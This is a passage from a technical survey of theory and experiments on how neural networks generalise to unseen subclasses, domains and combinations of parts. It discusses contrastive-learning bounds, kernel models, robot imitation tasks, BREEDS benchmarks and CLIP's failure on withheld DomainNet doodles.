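Shen and colleagues extended their small case to many classes with many pictures each, in a model where the chance of a tie between two pictures depends only on whether they share a class and whether they share a domain. Their theorem requires b and c to be greater than d, and a to be greater than b and c. They call the set-up highly stylised. HaoChen and colleagues dropped the condition on c and the model's symmetry.

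Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, analyse a different procedure. It starts with a teacher, a classifier trained on the source domain that may mislabel the whole target domain. A second classifier must agree with the teacher on the source as far as possible and, in both domains, almost always give a picture and its slightly altered versions the same label. Labels can then spread from Brittanys to bulldogs through the pictures in between.

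For this to work, Brittanys and bulldogs together must form one connected mass. Any part holding up to half of it must have a neighbourhood larger than itself by some factor s above 1. The bound is

target error ≤ max((s + 1)/(s − 1), 3) · 8qμ/m

Here μ is an upper limit on how often the true label changes between a picture and its altered versions. The margin m is how much more often the teacher gives a source subclass its right label than any wrong one, and q is the largest ratio of a subclass's frequency in the target to its counterpart's frequency in the source. With s = 1.5, q = 1, m = 0.8 and μ = 0.001, the error is at most 5%. This theorem has no unstated constants, unlike the one on contrastive training.

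But the proof needs a stronger assumption about the data. According to HaoChen and colleagues, the assumption amounts to b being larger than c, which is false in the four-breed example. They object that transfer can work in two directions. A readout for dogs and cats can carry over from photographs to sketches, and a readout for photographs and sketches can carry over from dogs to cats. Swapping the roles of class and domain swaps b and c, so a condition that b is larger can explain transfer in only one direction.

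Older theory relied on the domains being hard to tell apart. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, is the standard reference. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019) gives the bound in this form:

target error ≤ source error + divergence + λ

The divergence is the largest difference between the two domains in how often a pair of classifiers from the family under study disagrees. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that researchers can estimate it from unlabelled pictures, in practice by training a classifier to separate the domains. The last term, λ, is the smallest total error that any one classifier in the family can achieve across both domains.

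The four-breed example shows that this bound can be far above the actual error. One linear classifier labels everything a dog. Another labels everything in the source a cat and everything in the target a dog, which is possible because the encoder keeps the domain pattern. The two disagree on all of the source and none of the target, so the divergence is 1 and the bound allows an error of 100%, although the actual error is zero.

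Making the domains indistinguishable does not guarantee success either. An encoder could place bulldogs on top of Persians, and tabbies on top of Brittanys. Source error and divergence would both be zero, but every target prediction would be wrong. Only λ would reflect the failure. It would be 1, but nobody can measure it without target labels. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) makes the general point that adaptation is hopeless when λ is large.

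### When the encoder has never met the subclass

The theorem on contrastive training covers only missing labels, so the encoder's training sample must still include bulldogs. It need not include any particular bulldog picture, as HaoChen and colleagues note that their results extend to encoders trained on a large enough sample.

The proof needs this requirement. The contrastive loss is an average over the pictures sampled in training, so a breed that is never sampled has no effect on it. The proof also lets the encoder give any picture any representation, so an encoder that puts the missing bulldogs among the Persians reaches the same minimum as one that puts them among the Brittanys. In practice, the network's architecture and the course of training determine where the bulldogs go, and the theorem covers neither.

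Garg and colleagues measured how the unlabelled target pictures affect accuracy. They started from random weights and, after any contrastive training, trained the whole network on labelled source pictures. The table gives percentage accuracy on the target subclasses for Living-17, Entity-30 and two similar benchmarks.

| Benchmark | No contrastive training | Contrastive training on source only | Contrastive training on source and target |
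|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 60.2 | 67.3 | 74.1 |
| Nonliving-26 | 45.4 | 49.1 | 57.4 |
| Entity-13 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 76.9 |
| Entity-30 | 55.7 | 58.5 | 66.6 |

Including the target pictures added between 5 and 8 points, though some of that gain may come simply from having more pictures. The first two columns matter more for strictly "unseen" classes, because there the target subclasses were absent from every stage of training. On Living-17, where guessing would score about 6%, a network trained without the test subclasses scored 60.2%. Networks evidently generalise considerably to wholly new subclasses, and the theorem does not explain why.

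*Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, a later paper, does allow for classes that were absent from contrastive training. It considers the region of the representation space formed by all weighted averages of the training classes' means. If the mean of a new class lies at distance δ from this region, that distance adds at most 2LRδ to the bound on the class's loss, where R is the greatest length of any representation and L is the maximum rate at which the loss can change. If L and R are both 1, a distance of 0.1 adds at most 0.2.

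This theorem does not cover the bulldog problem, because its readout uses the new class's own mean, so someone has to supply labelled bulldogs. The region also includes points halfway between dogs and cats, so we cannot infer which familiar class a new one belongs to from the fact that it lies inside. The derivation relies on an approximation that holds only for small shifts. It also subtracts the penalty from the bound on the loss, so a larger shift would appear to improve the guarantee. The accompanying discussion treats the shift as harmful, which suggests that the sign is a mistake.

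A theorem for entirely absent subclasses would have to assume something about how new classes resemble old ones. *The Trade-off between Universality and Label Efficiency of Representations from Contrastive Learning* (2023) shows that when the test data differ from the data used in contrastive training, no informative bound is possible without further assumptions about the data and the representations. It therefore analyses a simplified linear model, in which training on a diverse mixture of tasks gives the encoder all the features those tasks depend on. However, the readout then needs more labelled examples than it would after contrastive training on the target task alone.

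## Which cases can be left out of training: theorems and tests

A new class can be related to familiar ones by combining their parts. For example, a sketch of a dog is a new combination for a network that has trained on photographs of dogs and sketches of cats. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts, so the amount of data a network needs depends heavily on whether it must train on the combinations themselves.

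### What a model that adds up parts can predict

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, worked out how kernel models handle new combinations. A kernel model keeps its representation fixed and trains only a readout. Its output for a new input is a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training examples, where similarity is the inner product of two representations. Very wide networks, and networks that start from large weights, behave approximately like kernel models.

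The theory also assumes that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. A red circle is then as similar to a blue circle as to an orange one. This assumption is meant to rule out nearness between parts, so that the model can generalise only from shared parts. If the encoder placed red closer to orange than to blue, the model could use that as well, and it would be impossible to tell which of the two explained its success.

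Suppose training includes cat photographs, dog photographs and cat sketches, but no dog sketches. A dog sketch shares "dog" with the dog photographs, "sketch" with the cat sketches, and nothing with the cat photographs. Its similarities therefore contribute one amount that depends on its being a dog and another that depends on its being a sketch. No training example shares both parts, so nothing in the sum can depend on the combination:

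f(dog, sketch) = f₁(dog) + f₂(sketch)

Any constant can go into either term. For pairs that occurred in training, the model adds a third term, f₁₂, which can take any value. The model can therefore learn any set of training answers, however irregular, but its output for a new pair can only be the sum of the first two terms.

The table applies this to two questions, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. The last row gives the prediction of a model that fits the three training answers by addition alone.

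| Input | Is it a dog? | Is exactly one of "dog" and "sketch" true? |
|---|---|---|
| Cat photograph | −1 | −1 |
| Dog photograph | +1 | +1 |
| Cat sketch | −1 | +1 |
| Dog sketch (withheld) | +1 | −1 |
| Prediction for the dog sketch | +1 | +3 |

For the first question, changing a cat photograph into a sketch leaves the answer at −1, so the sum correctly gives the dog sketch the same answer as the dog photograph. The second question is an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Changing a cat photograph into a sketch now adds 2 to the answer. Adding the same 2 to the dog photograph's +1 gives the dog sketch +3, but the right answer is −1.

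In a table this small, the training data don't determine the answer. The three training answers also fit the rule "dog or sketch or both", under which a positive answer would be correct. The limit matters more in larger tables, where the training data do determine the answer. Suppose that many items belong to two hidden groups, and the model has to decide whether two items are in the same group. If A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. But matching has the form of an exclusive-or, so the model can't express it by adding a value for A to a value for C. Lippl and Stachenfeld proved that kernel models of this kind can't generalise on the task, although they can learn every training pair.

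Networks that change their representations during training can overcome this limit. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained networks with one hidden layer on the matching task, starting from very small weights, which makes the representation change more. These networks got the new pairs right. Each hidden unit had ended up with identical weights for items in the same group, so what it had learned about one pair applied to others. An image network trained on pairs of handwritten digits also generalised on this task, but only when the two digits were some distance apart in the picture, and not at all when they lay on top of each other.

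### Additive tasks that still go wrong

An additive model can be able to represent a rule that its training data don't determine. For example, suppose the question is "Is it both a dog and a sketch?" and the dog photographs are left out of training. The answer is −1 for cat photographs and cat sketches and +1 for dog sketches, so addition gives +1 for dog photographs, which is wrong. The three training answers fit "Is it a dog?" just as well as the intended question.

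Lippl and Stachenfeld identified two further problems. They call the first a memorisation leak. In their example, each of two parts stands for a whole number from −4 to 4, and the target is the sum of the two numbers. Training includes the 17 pairs that contain a zero and leaves out the other 64. The model learns the training pairs perfectly, but its answers for new pairs are too small by a constant factor

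m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

Here p is the number of values that training pairs with every value. In this example, p is 1. S is the similarity of two inputs that share one part, on a scale from 0 for inputs with nothing in common to 1 for identical inputs. If the representation encodes only the separate parts, S is 0.5 and m is 1. If it also encodes whole combinations, S is lower. When S is 0.4, for example, m is 0.67 and the model's answer to 3 + 4 is about 4.7. If p were 4 instead of 1, m would rise to 0.89.

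The leak occurs because gradient descent, the usual training method, finds the smallest readout weights that fit the training data. Spreading an answer over several terms keeps the weights small, so part of each training answer goes into the term for that particular pair. A new pair has no such term, so that part of the answer is lost. The answer keeps its sign, so the leak harms yes-or-no classification less than predictions of an amount. The formula also doesn't depend on whether the new values lie inside or outside the range of the fully paired ones.

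The second problem is that a model can learn a shortcut that gives wrong answers on the withheld cases. In this task, a context cue tells the model which of two features decides the category. Each feature has six possible values, three for each category. In the hardest version, training leaves out every case in which the first feature points to category 2 and the second to category 1. Among the remaining cases, the context alone predicts the right answer two-thirds of the time. Models that rely on it memorise the exceptions and then get every withheld case wrong, because the context predicts the wrong category in all of them. A model scored either 100% or 0%, depending on how strongly its representation encoded pairs of parts. When training left out fewer combinations, the context was less informative and most models succeeded.

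Lippl and Stachenfeld looked for both problems in ordinary image networks, using handwritten digits or small photographs as the parts. The networks' answers to new sums were too small by a roughly constant factor. This error was smaller when the researchers moved the two images further apart or enlarged the training set, as the theory predicts. On the context task, the networks did better than chance on the easier versions and worse than chance on the hardest.

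The agreement is only qualitative. The networks' representations changed considerably during training, which the theory does not allow for, and the formula did not give the right amount of shrinkage. The formula also failed on 1,800 encoders that other researchers had trained to represent separate properties of simple shapes. Those encoders probably place neighbouring positions close together, whereas the theory assumes that any two different values of a part are equally similar. Averaged over many versions of each task, the encoders' answers were still close to sums, and none of the encoders could generalise systematically on the matching task.

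With random weights, adding ReLU layers makes the representation encode whole combinations increasingly strongly, until the readout is effectively a lookup table. Adding fully connected layers to the digit network, whose weights were trained, also made its sums worse. Yang and colleagues derived the opposite effect of depth for trained linear networks with parallel targets.

### What the encoder must look like if every readout is to transfer

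Uselis and colleagues approach the problem from the other end. They suppose that a linear readout does work on all combinations after training on a few, and ask how the encoder must then have arranged them. Their encoder is fixed, so "unseen" here means missing from the readout's training. They set three requirements:

- Divisibility: for every combination of values, some region of the representation space must receive exactly those labels from the readout.
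- Transferability: a readout trained on any permitted selection of combinations must classify all of them correctly.
- Stability: readouts trained on different permitted selections must give the same probabilities for every input.

For yes-or-no attributes, they prove that an encoder can meet all three only if each representation is a sum of vectors, one for each attribute, and changing one attribute moves the representation at right angles to the change from any other. The first condition amounts to perfect parallelism for every attribute at once.

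The proof relies on a known property of gradient descent. When a linear boundary can separate two classes, training with the standard logistic loss gradually turns the readout towards the boundary with the widest margin, the one farthest from the nearest examples on either side. If every permitted selection must lead to the same predictions, each example must lie exactly at the edge of that margin. Changing a picture from a photograph to a sketch then can't alter its score for "dog", so the change must run parallel to the boundary. The boundary's weights point in the direction of the change from cat to dog, so the two changes are at right angles.

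A small example shows why parallelism alone is too weak. Suppose cat photographs are at (0, 0), dog photographs at (2, 0), cat sketches at (1.5, 2) and dog sketches at (3.5, 2). The step from cat to dog is (2, 0) in both styles, so parallelism is 1. A widest-margin readout trained on everything except the dog sketches labels them correctly. But if the cat sketches are left out instead, the boundary is at 1 on the first coordinate, so the cat sketches, at 1.5, are labelled as dogs. If the change of style were (0, 2), at right angles to the change of animal, the boundary would be at 1 whichever sketches were left out, and every label would be right. The right angle keeps a change of style from moving points across the boundary, as re-centring did in the geometry section.

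The theorem covers two kinds of training selection for k attributes. The first is any selection of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. With ten attributes, that is 513 of 1,024. Each value of an attribute occurs in exactly 512 combinations, so any 513 must include both values of every attribute. The second is the scheme mentioned earlier, a starting case plus one change for each attribute, which uses only 1 + k combinations, or 11 of 1,024. Conversely, if the encoder has this arrangement, a readout trained on either kind of selection classifies every combination correctly. The encoder also needs at least k dimensions, however many values each attribute has.

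So for a suitable encoder, the readout can be trained without 99% of the cases. The theorem does not cover how an encoder becomes suitable, or how many combinations it must be trained on. Stability is also a strict requirement, because a readout could label every combination correctly without giving identical probabilities after every possible retraining. The proof does not describe encoders that meet only this weaker condition.

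Uselis and colleagues measured how close existing image encoders come to the ideal. They tested several versions of CLIP, the related model SigLIP, and DINO, which learns from images without captions, on three image datasets with known attributes. They first restricted the representations to the directions that the readouts use and equalised the spread across directions. A sum of one vector per attribute value then explained 40% to 60% of the variation, compared with 12% to 42% for the random baselines. The average cosine was about 0.53 to 0.55 between changes in the same attribute and 0.09 to 0.12 between changes in different attributes. In an encoder with random weights, the cosine between changes in different attributes was 0.32.

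The researchers also trained readouts on 10% of the combinations and tested them on another 10%. On all three collections, the encoders whose representations were closer to a sum had higher accuracy on the new combinations, and the random encoder had both the poorest fit and the lowest accuracy. This correlation fits the theory, but the encoders differ in many other ways, and some other difference might explain both the closer fit and the higher accuracy. The encoders' training data may also have contained the combinations that were new to the readout.

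### Covering the links between parts

When a network has to learn the whole task, not just a readout, training on a selection of cases that includes every part can still fail badly. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to imitate demonstrations. Each instruction named one of four objects to pick up, one of four containers to put it in and one of four buttons to press, giving 64 tasks.

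Four tasks are enough to include every object, container and button if one task combines the first of each, another combines the second of each, and so on. After training on these alone, the robot succeeded on 0.4% of attempts at the other 60 tasks. The researchers also chose a set of 16 tasks in which every object occurred once with every container and every button, and every container once with every button. After training on these, the robot succeeded on 78.2% of attempts at the other 48 tasks.

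Training on all 64 tasks gave 78.6%. The two percentages do not measure quite the same thing, because with no tasks left to withhold, this one is an average over tasks the robot had practised. The comparison also held the total number of demonstrations fixed, so each of the 16 tasks had four times as many as each of the 64. Training on the 16 tasks produced the better robot when demonstrations were scarce, but the gap narrowed as the total grew.

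Wang and colleagues also trained robots on many other selections of tasks. Among selections of the same size, robots generally succeeded more often on an unseen task when more of its three pairs (object and container, object and button, container and button) had occurred in training. This pattern was clearest for selections of up to 12 tasks, before performance levelled off. In a simpler version with only objects and containers, training on eight of the 16 pairs gave results similar to training on all 16.

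After training on four tasks, the robot could evidently already reach for each object and container, and it failed mainly because it had not learned which word in the instruction controlled which movement. It could not have learned this from those tasks, because the name of the object had always determined the container and the button. The researchers then gave the robot a single demonstration of each of the 64 tasks and trained it briefly again. Its success on the 60 tasks missing from the first round rose to 54.7%, whereas a new robot trained only on the same 64 demonstrations did much worse. Those 60 tasks were no longer strictly unseen, but one demonstration is too little to teach a movement from scratch.

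In these results, training had to include every part and enough of the links between parts for the network to work out what each part does, but most whole cases could be missing. The kernel theory leads to a similar conclusion. When cases have three or more parts, a model can use any pair of parts that occurred in training. It can therefore in principle solve the context task, which requires only the link between the context and each feature, even though the withheld cases combine the two features in new ways. Lippl and Stachenfeld describe a harder version with several context cues that mean the same thing, in which some features never occur with some of the cues in training. A sum can't solve that version because training lacks a link on which the answer depends.

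Some combinations of task elements are more important to include in training than others. In another of the robot experiments, the arm had to put two objects into different containers, but the instruction named only the second container, so the robot had to consider where the second object would go before placing the first. The researchers kept the number of training tasks at 12 but reduced the pairings of first object and second container that those tasks covered, from all 12 to nine, six and four. With fewer pairings, success on unseen tasks fell and the robot more often put the first object into the container meant for the second.

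Such links are still needed when the task is split into steps. A robot given only the part of the instruction for its current step generalised well from a few tasks when the steps were independent. But in the two-container task, it broke the rule much more often than a robot given the full instruction, because it was not told the second container's name while placing the first object.

A test with human demonstrations was much less successful. After training on nine of 27 tasks, the robot succeeded on 11.7% of attempts at the practised tasks and 13.0% at the others. These similar rates are consistent with the idea that whole tasks can be left out of training, but the evidence is weak because the robot failed most attempts even at the tasks it had practised.

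### Covering inputs by substitution

Chang and colleagues define coverage in terms of swapping interchangeable fragments. Their definition can determine whether the training data cover a given input. In their two-hop task, each input is a row of three symbols. One random table maps the first two symbols to an intermediate symbol, and a second random table maps the intermediate symbol and the third input symbol to the output. The training data contain only the inputs and outputs, not the intermediate symbols.

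Suppose the fragments AB and CD have the same intermediate symbol. Then ABE and CDE give the same output, and so do ABF and CDF. Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally equivalent when they share at least k contexts in the training data, such as E and F, and give the same output in each. If the training data also include ABG, then CDG is covered even if CDG itself never appears.

The researchers trained GPT-2, a language-model architecture, from random weights on a task with 50 symbols. They made the training examples from 70% of the entries in each table, which allow about 61,000 different inputs. If one shared context counts as sufficient evidence, a sample of 5,000 was enough to cover all the test inputs of this kind, but in practice the network needed more. With 10,000 training examples, it quickly learned the test inputs with many shared contexts, while its accuracy on those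 with few improved late or stayed low. With about 20,000, a third of the possible inputs, it got nearly all the test inputs right.

Chang and colleagues also proved that, for n symbols, the number of training examples a learner of this kind needs must grow roughly as n^(2.5 − 0.5/k). They measured an exponent of 2.26, close to the 2.25 that the formula gives for k = 2. The number of possible inputs grows faster, as n³, so the share of cases that training must include gets smaller as the task grows. Doubling the number of symbols multiplies the possible inputs by eight but the necessary examples by just under five. The exponent hardly changed between networks with 68 million and 1.5 billion weights, which suggests that a larger network can't make up for missing evidence.

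In the experiment, fragments with the same intermediate symbol came to lie close together inside the network, as measured by cosine similarity. The clusters were tighter when the training data contained more shared contexts, and fragments outside coverage did not cluster at all. The researchers altered the network's internal activity and confirmed that the clusters helped to produce the answers. The network generalised through nearness, but this nearness came from training evidence that the fragments were interchangeable and could not replace that evidence. In data from the web, where some concepts are far rarer than others, an input might be covered in principle but still have too little supporting evidence.

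### When parts and links are covered and the network still fails

A small change to the two-hop task rules out almost all substitution. Chang and colleagues let the second input symbol feed into the second table as well as the first. Fragments AB and CD with the same intermediate symbol are then interchangeable only if B and D are the same, because B and D also affect the output directly. The network failed to generalise fully even when training included 50,000 of the 61,000 possible inputs, and a network with 1.5 billion weights did little better.

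Accuracy reached 96% after 36,000 passes through the data, but the network had formed a separate cluster for each combination of intermediate symbol and second symbol, instead of one cluster for each intermediate symbol. It had learned many special cases when one rule would have been enough. Training the network to write out the intermediate symbol before the answer helped, but the network still did not reach the perfect score it achieved on the ordinary two-hop task under the same conditions.

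Pruthi and colleagues found an even clearer failure. Besides the chains of string operations described earlier, they used six random letter substitutions, each of which replaces every letter of the alphabet with another. All six can be applied in 720 different orders. The researchers trained networks on 576 of these orders and tested them on the rest. Each ordered pair of neighbouring substitutions occurs in 120 of the 720 orders, so a random selection of 576 almost certainly includes every pair many times. The networks could apply the training orders to new strings, but they got 0% right on new orders.

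Other networks were trained on the same orders with the result of every step written out, and these were almost perfect on new orders. The training data contained the same parts and links, but now it also showed what each substitution did on its own. A network given only the final result can fit the data by learning a separate letter table for each order, and those tables do not help with a new order. The cases that training has to cover therefore depend on what the data shows about the parts, as well as on which parts occur together.

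Networks trained to write out the steps still need coverage. Like the networks trained on final results, they became less accurate as the positions of the operations in testing differed more from those in training. They did well on chains of the length used in training, but became unreliable as the difference in length grew. On the string operations, where different chains can have the same effect, they sometimes gave the right final answer after incorrect intermediate steps, evidently because they had learned the answer from another chain and found a shortcut to it.

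Networks trained on final results depend on such equivalent chains. Their accuracy rose to roughly 80% as the researchers increased the share of test chains with an equivalent in training from none to all. Loosely equivalent chains were enough to produce high accuracy. It was 84% when the researchers removed only equivalents that gave the same output on at least 95% of inputs, but 4% when they removed all those that did so on at least 1%. A test that excludes nearly exact duplicates but not partial ones can therefore greatly exaggerate how well a network handles new combinations.

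To see whether this happens in realistic settings, Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 8B to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with several correct programs for each. They took nine problems with six programs each and put four programs per problem into the training data for none, five or all nine of the problems, keeping the total amount of training data constant. Accuracy on the remaining programs rose substantially when other solutions to the same problem were in the training data, and very little otherwise. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this pattern, so the model was not simply matching names to outputs.

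The evidence from real programs is harder to interpret than the evidence from letter substitutions. Performance on a few problems improved even though training included no other solution to them, perhaps because similar functions appeared under other names. The researchers also could not control for differences in the programs' libraries, length and structure, and they do not conclude that equivalence alone caused the gains.

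In all these experiments, whenever the researchers expected the network to handle a test case, every part of that case had occurred in training, and none of the results extends to a part that had not. The random tables of the two-hop task and the assumptions of the kernel theory both exclude any resemblance between parts. In photographs, however, even if a bulldog's face counts as a new part, it may look more like other dogs' faces than like a cat's, and an encoder could use that resemblance. Measuring how much it helps requires experiments that withhold whole kinds of image, because these theorems don't cover it.

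## Experiments that withhold kinds of image

To test whether a network trained on some breeds of dog recognises others, researchers need pictures labelled by breed. ImageNet has labels for more than 100 breeds. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) used ImageNet to build Living-17, Entity-30 and the two similar benchmarks from the section on proofs.

### New subclasses of familiar classes

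Santurkar and colleagues grouped ImageNet's classes into broader ones, then randomly split each group's subclasses evenly between training and testing. In Living-17, a network learns "dog" from bloodhounds and Pekinese and then has to recognise Great Pyrenees and papillons. The possible answers include "wolf" and "fox", so a new breed has to resemble the training dogs more than coyotes or Arctic foxes.

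The groups come from WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. The researchers rearranged it by hand because it groups things that look nothing alike, such as umbrellas and roofs, which are both "coverings".

The table gives percentage accuracy for ResNet-50, a widely used image network. For the last column, the researchers kept the encoder and refitted only the linear readout, using labelled pictures of the new subclasses.

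| Benchmark | Subclasses per class | Familiar subclasses | New subclasses | New subclasses, readout refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 20 | 91.5 | 62.5 | 79.3 |
| Entity-30 | 8 | 89.3 | 51.2 | 77.6 |
| Living-17 | 4 | 92.4 | 58.2 | 86.0 |
| Nonliving-26 | 4 | 88.1 | 41.8 | 76.6 |

Accuracy was 29 to 46 points lower on new subclasses than on familiar ones, but guessing would be right at most 8% of the time. A network can therefore recognise many members of a subclass left out of training. Refitting the readout recovered 17 to 35 points, so the encoder separated the new subclasses much better than the original readout's boundaries did.

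Santurkar and colleagues also made easier splits, in which training and test subclasses shared a close parent in the hierarchy, and harder ones, in which they came from more distant branches. Accuracy on new subclasses was much lower in the harder splits, while accuracy on familiar ones hardly changed. After the researchers refitted the readout, accuracy was about the same across all the splits. Relatedness therefore seems to affect whether an old boundary still works more than whether the encoder separates the new subclasses. However, the researchers measured relatedness in the hierarchy and did not check how close the subclasses were in the representation.

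People did much better on the new subclasses than the networks did. Each participant saw 20 pictures from each of two unnamed groups and then sorted 12 more pictures between them. Their accuracy fell only slightly when the new pictures showed new subclasses, and on Entity-30 and Living-17 the fall was within the margin of error. On the same two-way task, the best network was more accurate than people on familiar subclasses but less accurate on new ones. The comparison is not entirely fair, because participants had already seen many kinds of dog, even though the group names were hidden, whereas the network had trained on only half the subclasses.

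Hiding random patches of the training pictures raised the accuracy of a smaller network, ResNet-18, on the new subclasses of Living-17 from 58.2% to 59.6%. Replacing the pictures' natural textures with artistic styles lowered it to 44.0%, but accuracy on familiar subclasses also fell, from 92.0% to 79.2%.

### Newer models and earlier exposure

Some newer classifiers do better without extra data. A generative classifier learns what the pictures in each class look like and chooses the class that makes a new picture most probable. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) trained such classifiers from scratch on Living-17 and Entity-30. They were more accurate on new subclasses than ordinary classifiers that were equally accurate on familiar ones, and the difference was larger on Entity-30. The ordinary classifiers came from the original 2020 study, so the comparison leaves out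 more recent ones.

Most of the other gains come from first training the encoder on more pictures, as in the contrastive training described in the section on proofs. How the encoder is then adapted also matters. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) compared two ways of adapting a pretrained encoder on ten shifts, including Living-17 and Entity-30. Retraining the whole network generally gave higher accuracy on familiar kinds of data, but fitting only a linear readout worked better when the test data were very different. The paper's explanation is that retraining distorts the encoder's features. A pretrained encoder may already place bulldogs well, and further training on only Brittanys and Persians can make that placement worse.

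It is also hard to know what a pretrained model has not seen. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) notes that CLIP was trained on so much of the web that unfamiliar test pictures are hard to find. The researchers tried to make CLIP forget DomainNet pictures by training it until it could not distinguish them from random noise, and its accuracy then dropped considerably. This procedure may damage more than the memory of particular pictures, so the drop does not cleanly measure how much earlier exposure had helped. Kempf and colleagues avoided the problem by training CLIP from the start on a known set of pictures.

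### Familiar classes in an unfamiliar domain

The researchers combined photographs covering all 345 DomainNet classes with DomainNet's clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and doodles in their training sets. For each test domain, they withheld 15 classes, including lions, bananas and saxophones, and varied what else the training set contained. They kept its total size roughly constant, so adding one domain meant using fewer pictures from others.

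The table gives percentage accuracy on the 15 withheld classes in three of the test domains, averaged over three training runs.

| Training pictures | Sketches | Clipart | Doodles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5 | 20.3 | 0.8 |
| Photographs and the four other domains | 30.1 | 27.4 | 4.8 |
| Photographs and 330 classes from the test domain | 19.2 | 17.1 | 2.0 |
| Photographs, the four other domains and 330 classes from the test domain | 28.1 | 27.6 | 1.7 |
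| The same, plus the 15 test classes from the test domain | 44.3 | 36.6 | 51.5 |

Adding the other domains raised accuracy on sketches by almost 11 points, even though the model trained on no DomainNet sketches. Clipart and paintings helped most with sketches, while infographics and doodles added little or slightly lowered accuracy. Sketches were the most helpful addition for recognising clipart. Accuracy on paintings was about 34% with or without the other domains.

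These models were still less accurate than one that had trained on sketches of the withheld classes. Kempf and colleagues added such sketches to the training set in stages to see how many would close the gap. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number added and reached its maximum only when all of them were included, so a few sketches were not enough even with the other domains present.

The main results were similar with other image encoders and another contrastive loss. With CC12M, a much larger set of captioned pictures, the model trained mostly on photographs already scored 48.3% on the withheld sketches. CC12M contains many sketches, so the test classes were probably no longer fully withheld.

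### Why partial exposure can hurt

The drop from 30.1% to 28.1% after adding sketches of 330 classes is about as large as the variation between training runs, so the main question is why so many sketches did not help.

The suspected shortcut, assigning any sketch to one of the 330 classes that had sketches in training, depends on the answer options. CLIP chooses among captions for all 345 classes, including those 330. A sketched lion may resemble a photographed lion, but the model has learned in training that sketches show other classes.

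Kempf and colleagues tested this by replacing the training sketches with sketches of classes that were not among the answer options. This let the model learn what sketches look like without learning to favour any of the wrong answers. Accuracy on the withheld classes rose from 28.1% to 36.9%, and from 19.2% to 27.1% in the mixture without the other domains. A conventional classifier showed the same pattern. Its accuracy was 27.4% after training without sketches, 22.2% after training on sketches of competing classes and 30.1% after training on sketches of classes outside the options.

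The replacement sketches came from a different collection, so other differences between the collections might have contributed. A further experiment makes this less likely. The researchers kept all the replacement sketches in the training set, added sketches of the competing classes and then reduced the number of those classes step by step. With two exceptions, accuracy rose as competing classes were removed, even though the model was trained on fewer sketched classes.

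The model's error resembles the shortcut in the context task of Lippl and Stachenfeld. Training on part of a domain can teach the model how the domain looks, but also which classes to expect in it, and that expectation can cancel the benefit. Developers can't easily prevent this in a general-purpose model, because they don't know which answer options its users will supply. The 36.9% score also suggests that new combinations of familiar classes and domains contribute to CLIP's general abilities. Kempf and colleagues think such combinations may explain why removing images that resemble test sketches from web data did CLIP little harm.

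### The failure on doodles

After training on the other domains and on doodles of 330 classes, the model recognised 50.7% of doodles from those classes, but only 1.7% from the 15 classes whose doodles were withheld. Adding doodles of the 15 classes to training raised the 1.7% to 51.5%, so they were not unusually hard to recognise.

This result is strong evidence against the idea that a model can handle a new combination once it has seen each part separately. The model had seen lions as photographs, paintings, sketches, clipart and infographics, and had seen hundreds of other things as doodles, but it still failed almost completely on doodles of lions.

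Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions, because about half of those for DomainNet pictures named the domain, as in "a doodle of a cat". This could encourage the model to represent doodles far from pictures in other domains. With the neutral captions described in the first section, the final representations of doodles moved closer to those of other domains, but accuracy on the withheld classes was only 0.7%.

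Two domains can overlap without their classes matching up, as noted in the section on proofs. CLIP chooses the caption whose representation is most similar to the picture's, so if the doodled lions had moved close enough to the photographed ones, the model would usually have given both the same answer. The doodles as a group moved nearer to other pictures, but most of the unseen doodles evidently ended up near the wrong captions. The experiment therefore shows that closeness between domains is not sufficient for generalisation, though closeness between matching classes may be.

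To find where the processing diverged, the researchers compared the network's intermediate layers using CKA, a measure of similarity between representations. Doodles were the least similar to the other domains, and the difference was larger for the withheld classes. The researchers also estimated each neuron's contribution to the score for the right class by approximating the effect of setting the neuron to zero. They kept the most important 10% of neurons in each layer and traced the strongest connections into them. For the withheld classes, the resulting circuits had a similarity score of 0.211 for doodles, compared with 0.258 to 0.278 for the other domains.

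These findings fit the idea of a partly separate route for doodles. The successful cases also provide some evidence, since adding more domains to models trained on CC12M raised accuracy and also increased the overlap between the most important features of different domains, by 7.1 percentage points for clipart and 4.1 for sketches.

Both kinds of evidence are correlational. Switching off a neuron can show that it affects an answer, but the researchers did not make the network share more circuits and then test whether it recognised more unseen doodles. The circuit comparison also comes from a single model, in which doodles were the only domain with withheld classes. Doodles contain few of the visual details found in other pictures, which could cause both the separate circuits and the errors. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the lack of shared visual features limits how much the network shares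 circuits.

Doodles are an extreme case, but accuracy can also drop on other images made of familiar parts. *MicroCLIP* (2026) describes a model that matches microscope pictures with text. It was 98.5% accurate on familiar kinds of picture and 67.7% accurate on new pairings of a cell structure with a cell line (a population of cells grown in the laboratory). The best general-purpose model scored 5.1% on the new pairings.

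The number of different combinations in the training set can matter more than the number of pictures. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained image generators on part of a grid of paired properties, with every value of each property appearing at least once. Adding new pairs to the training set improved results on withheld pairs more than adding more pictures of pairs already in it.

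### Which classes teach a network to separate others

If training can include only some classes, it would help to know which ones give boundaries useful for the rest. Baena, Drumetz and Gripon (2024), in *On Transfer in Classification*, fitted a linear readout to each pair of classes and counted how many other pairs it also separated. A readout separates two classes if most pictures of one are on one side of its boundary and most pictures of the other are on the opposite side, with an average error below a chosen limit.

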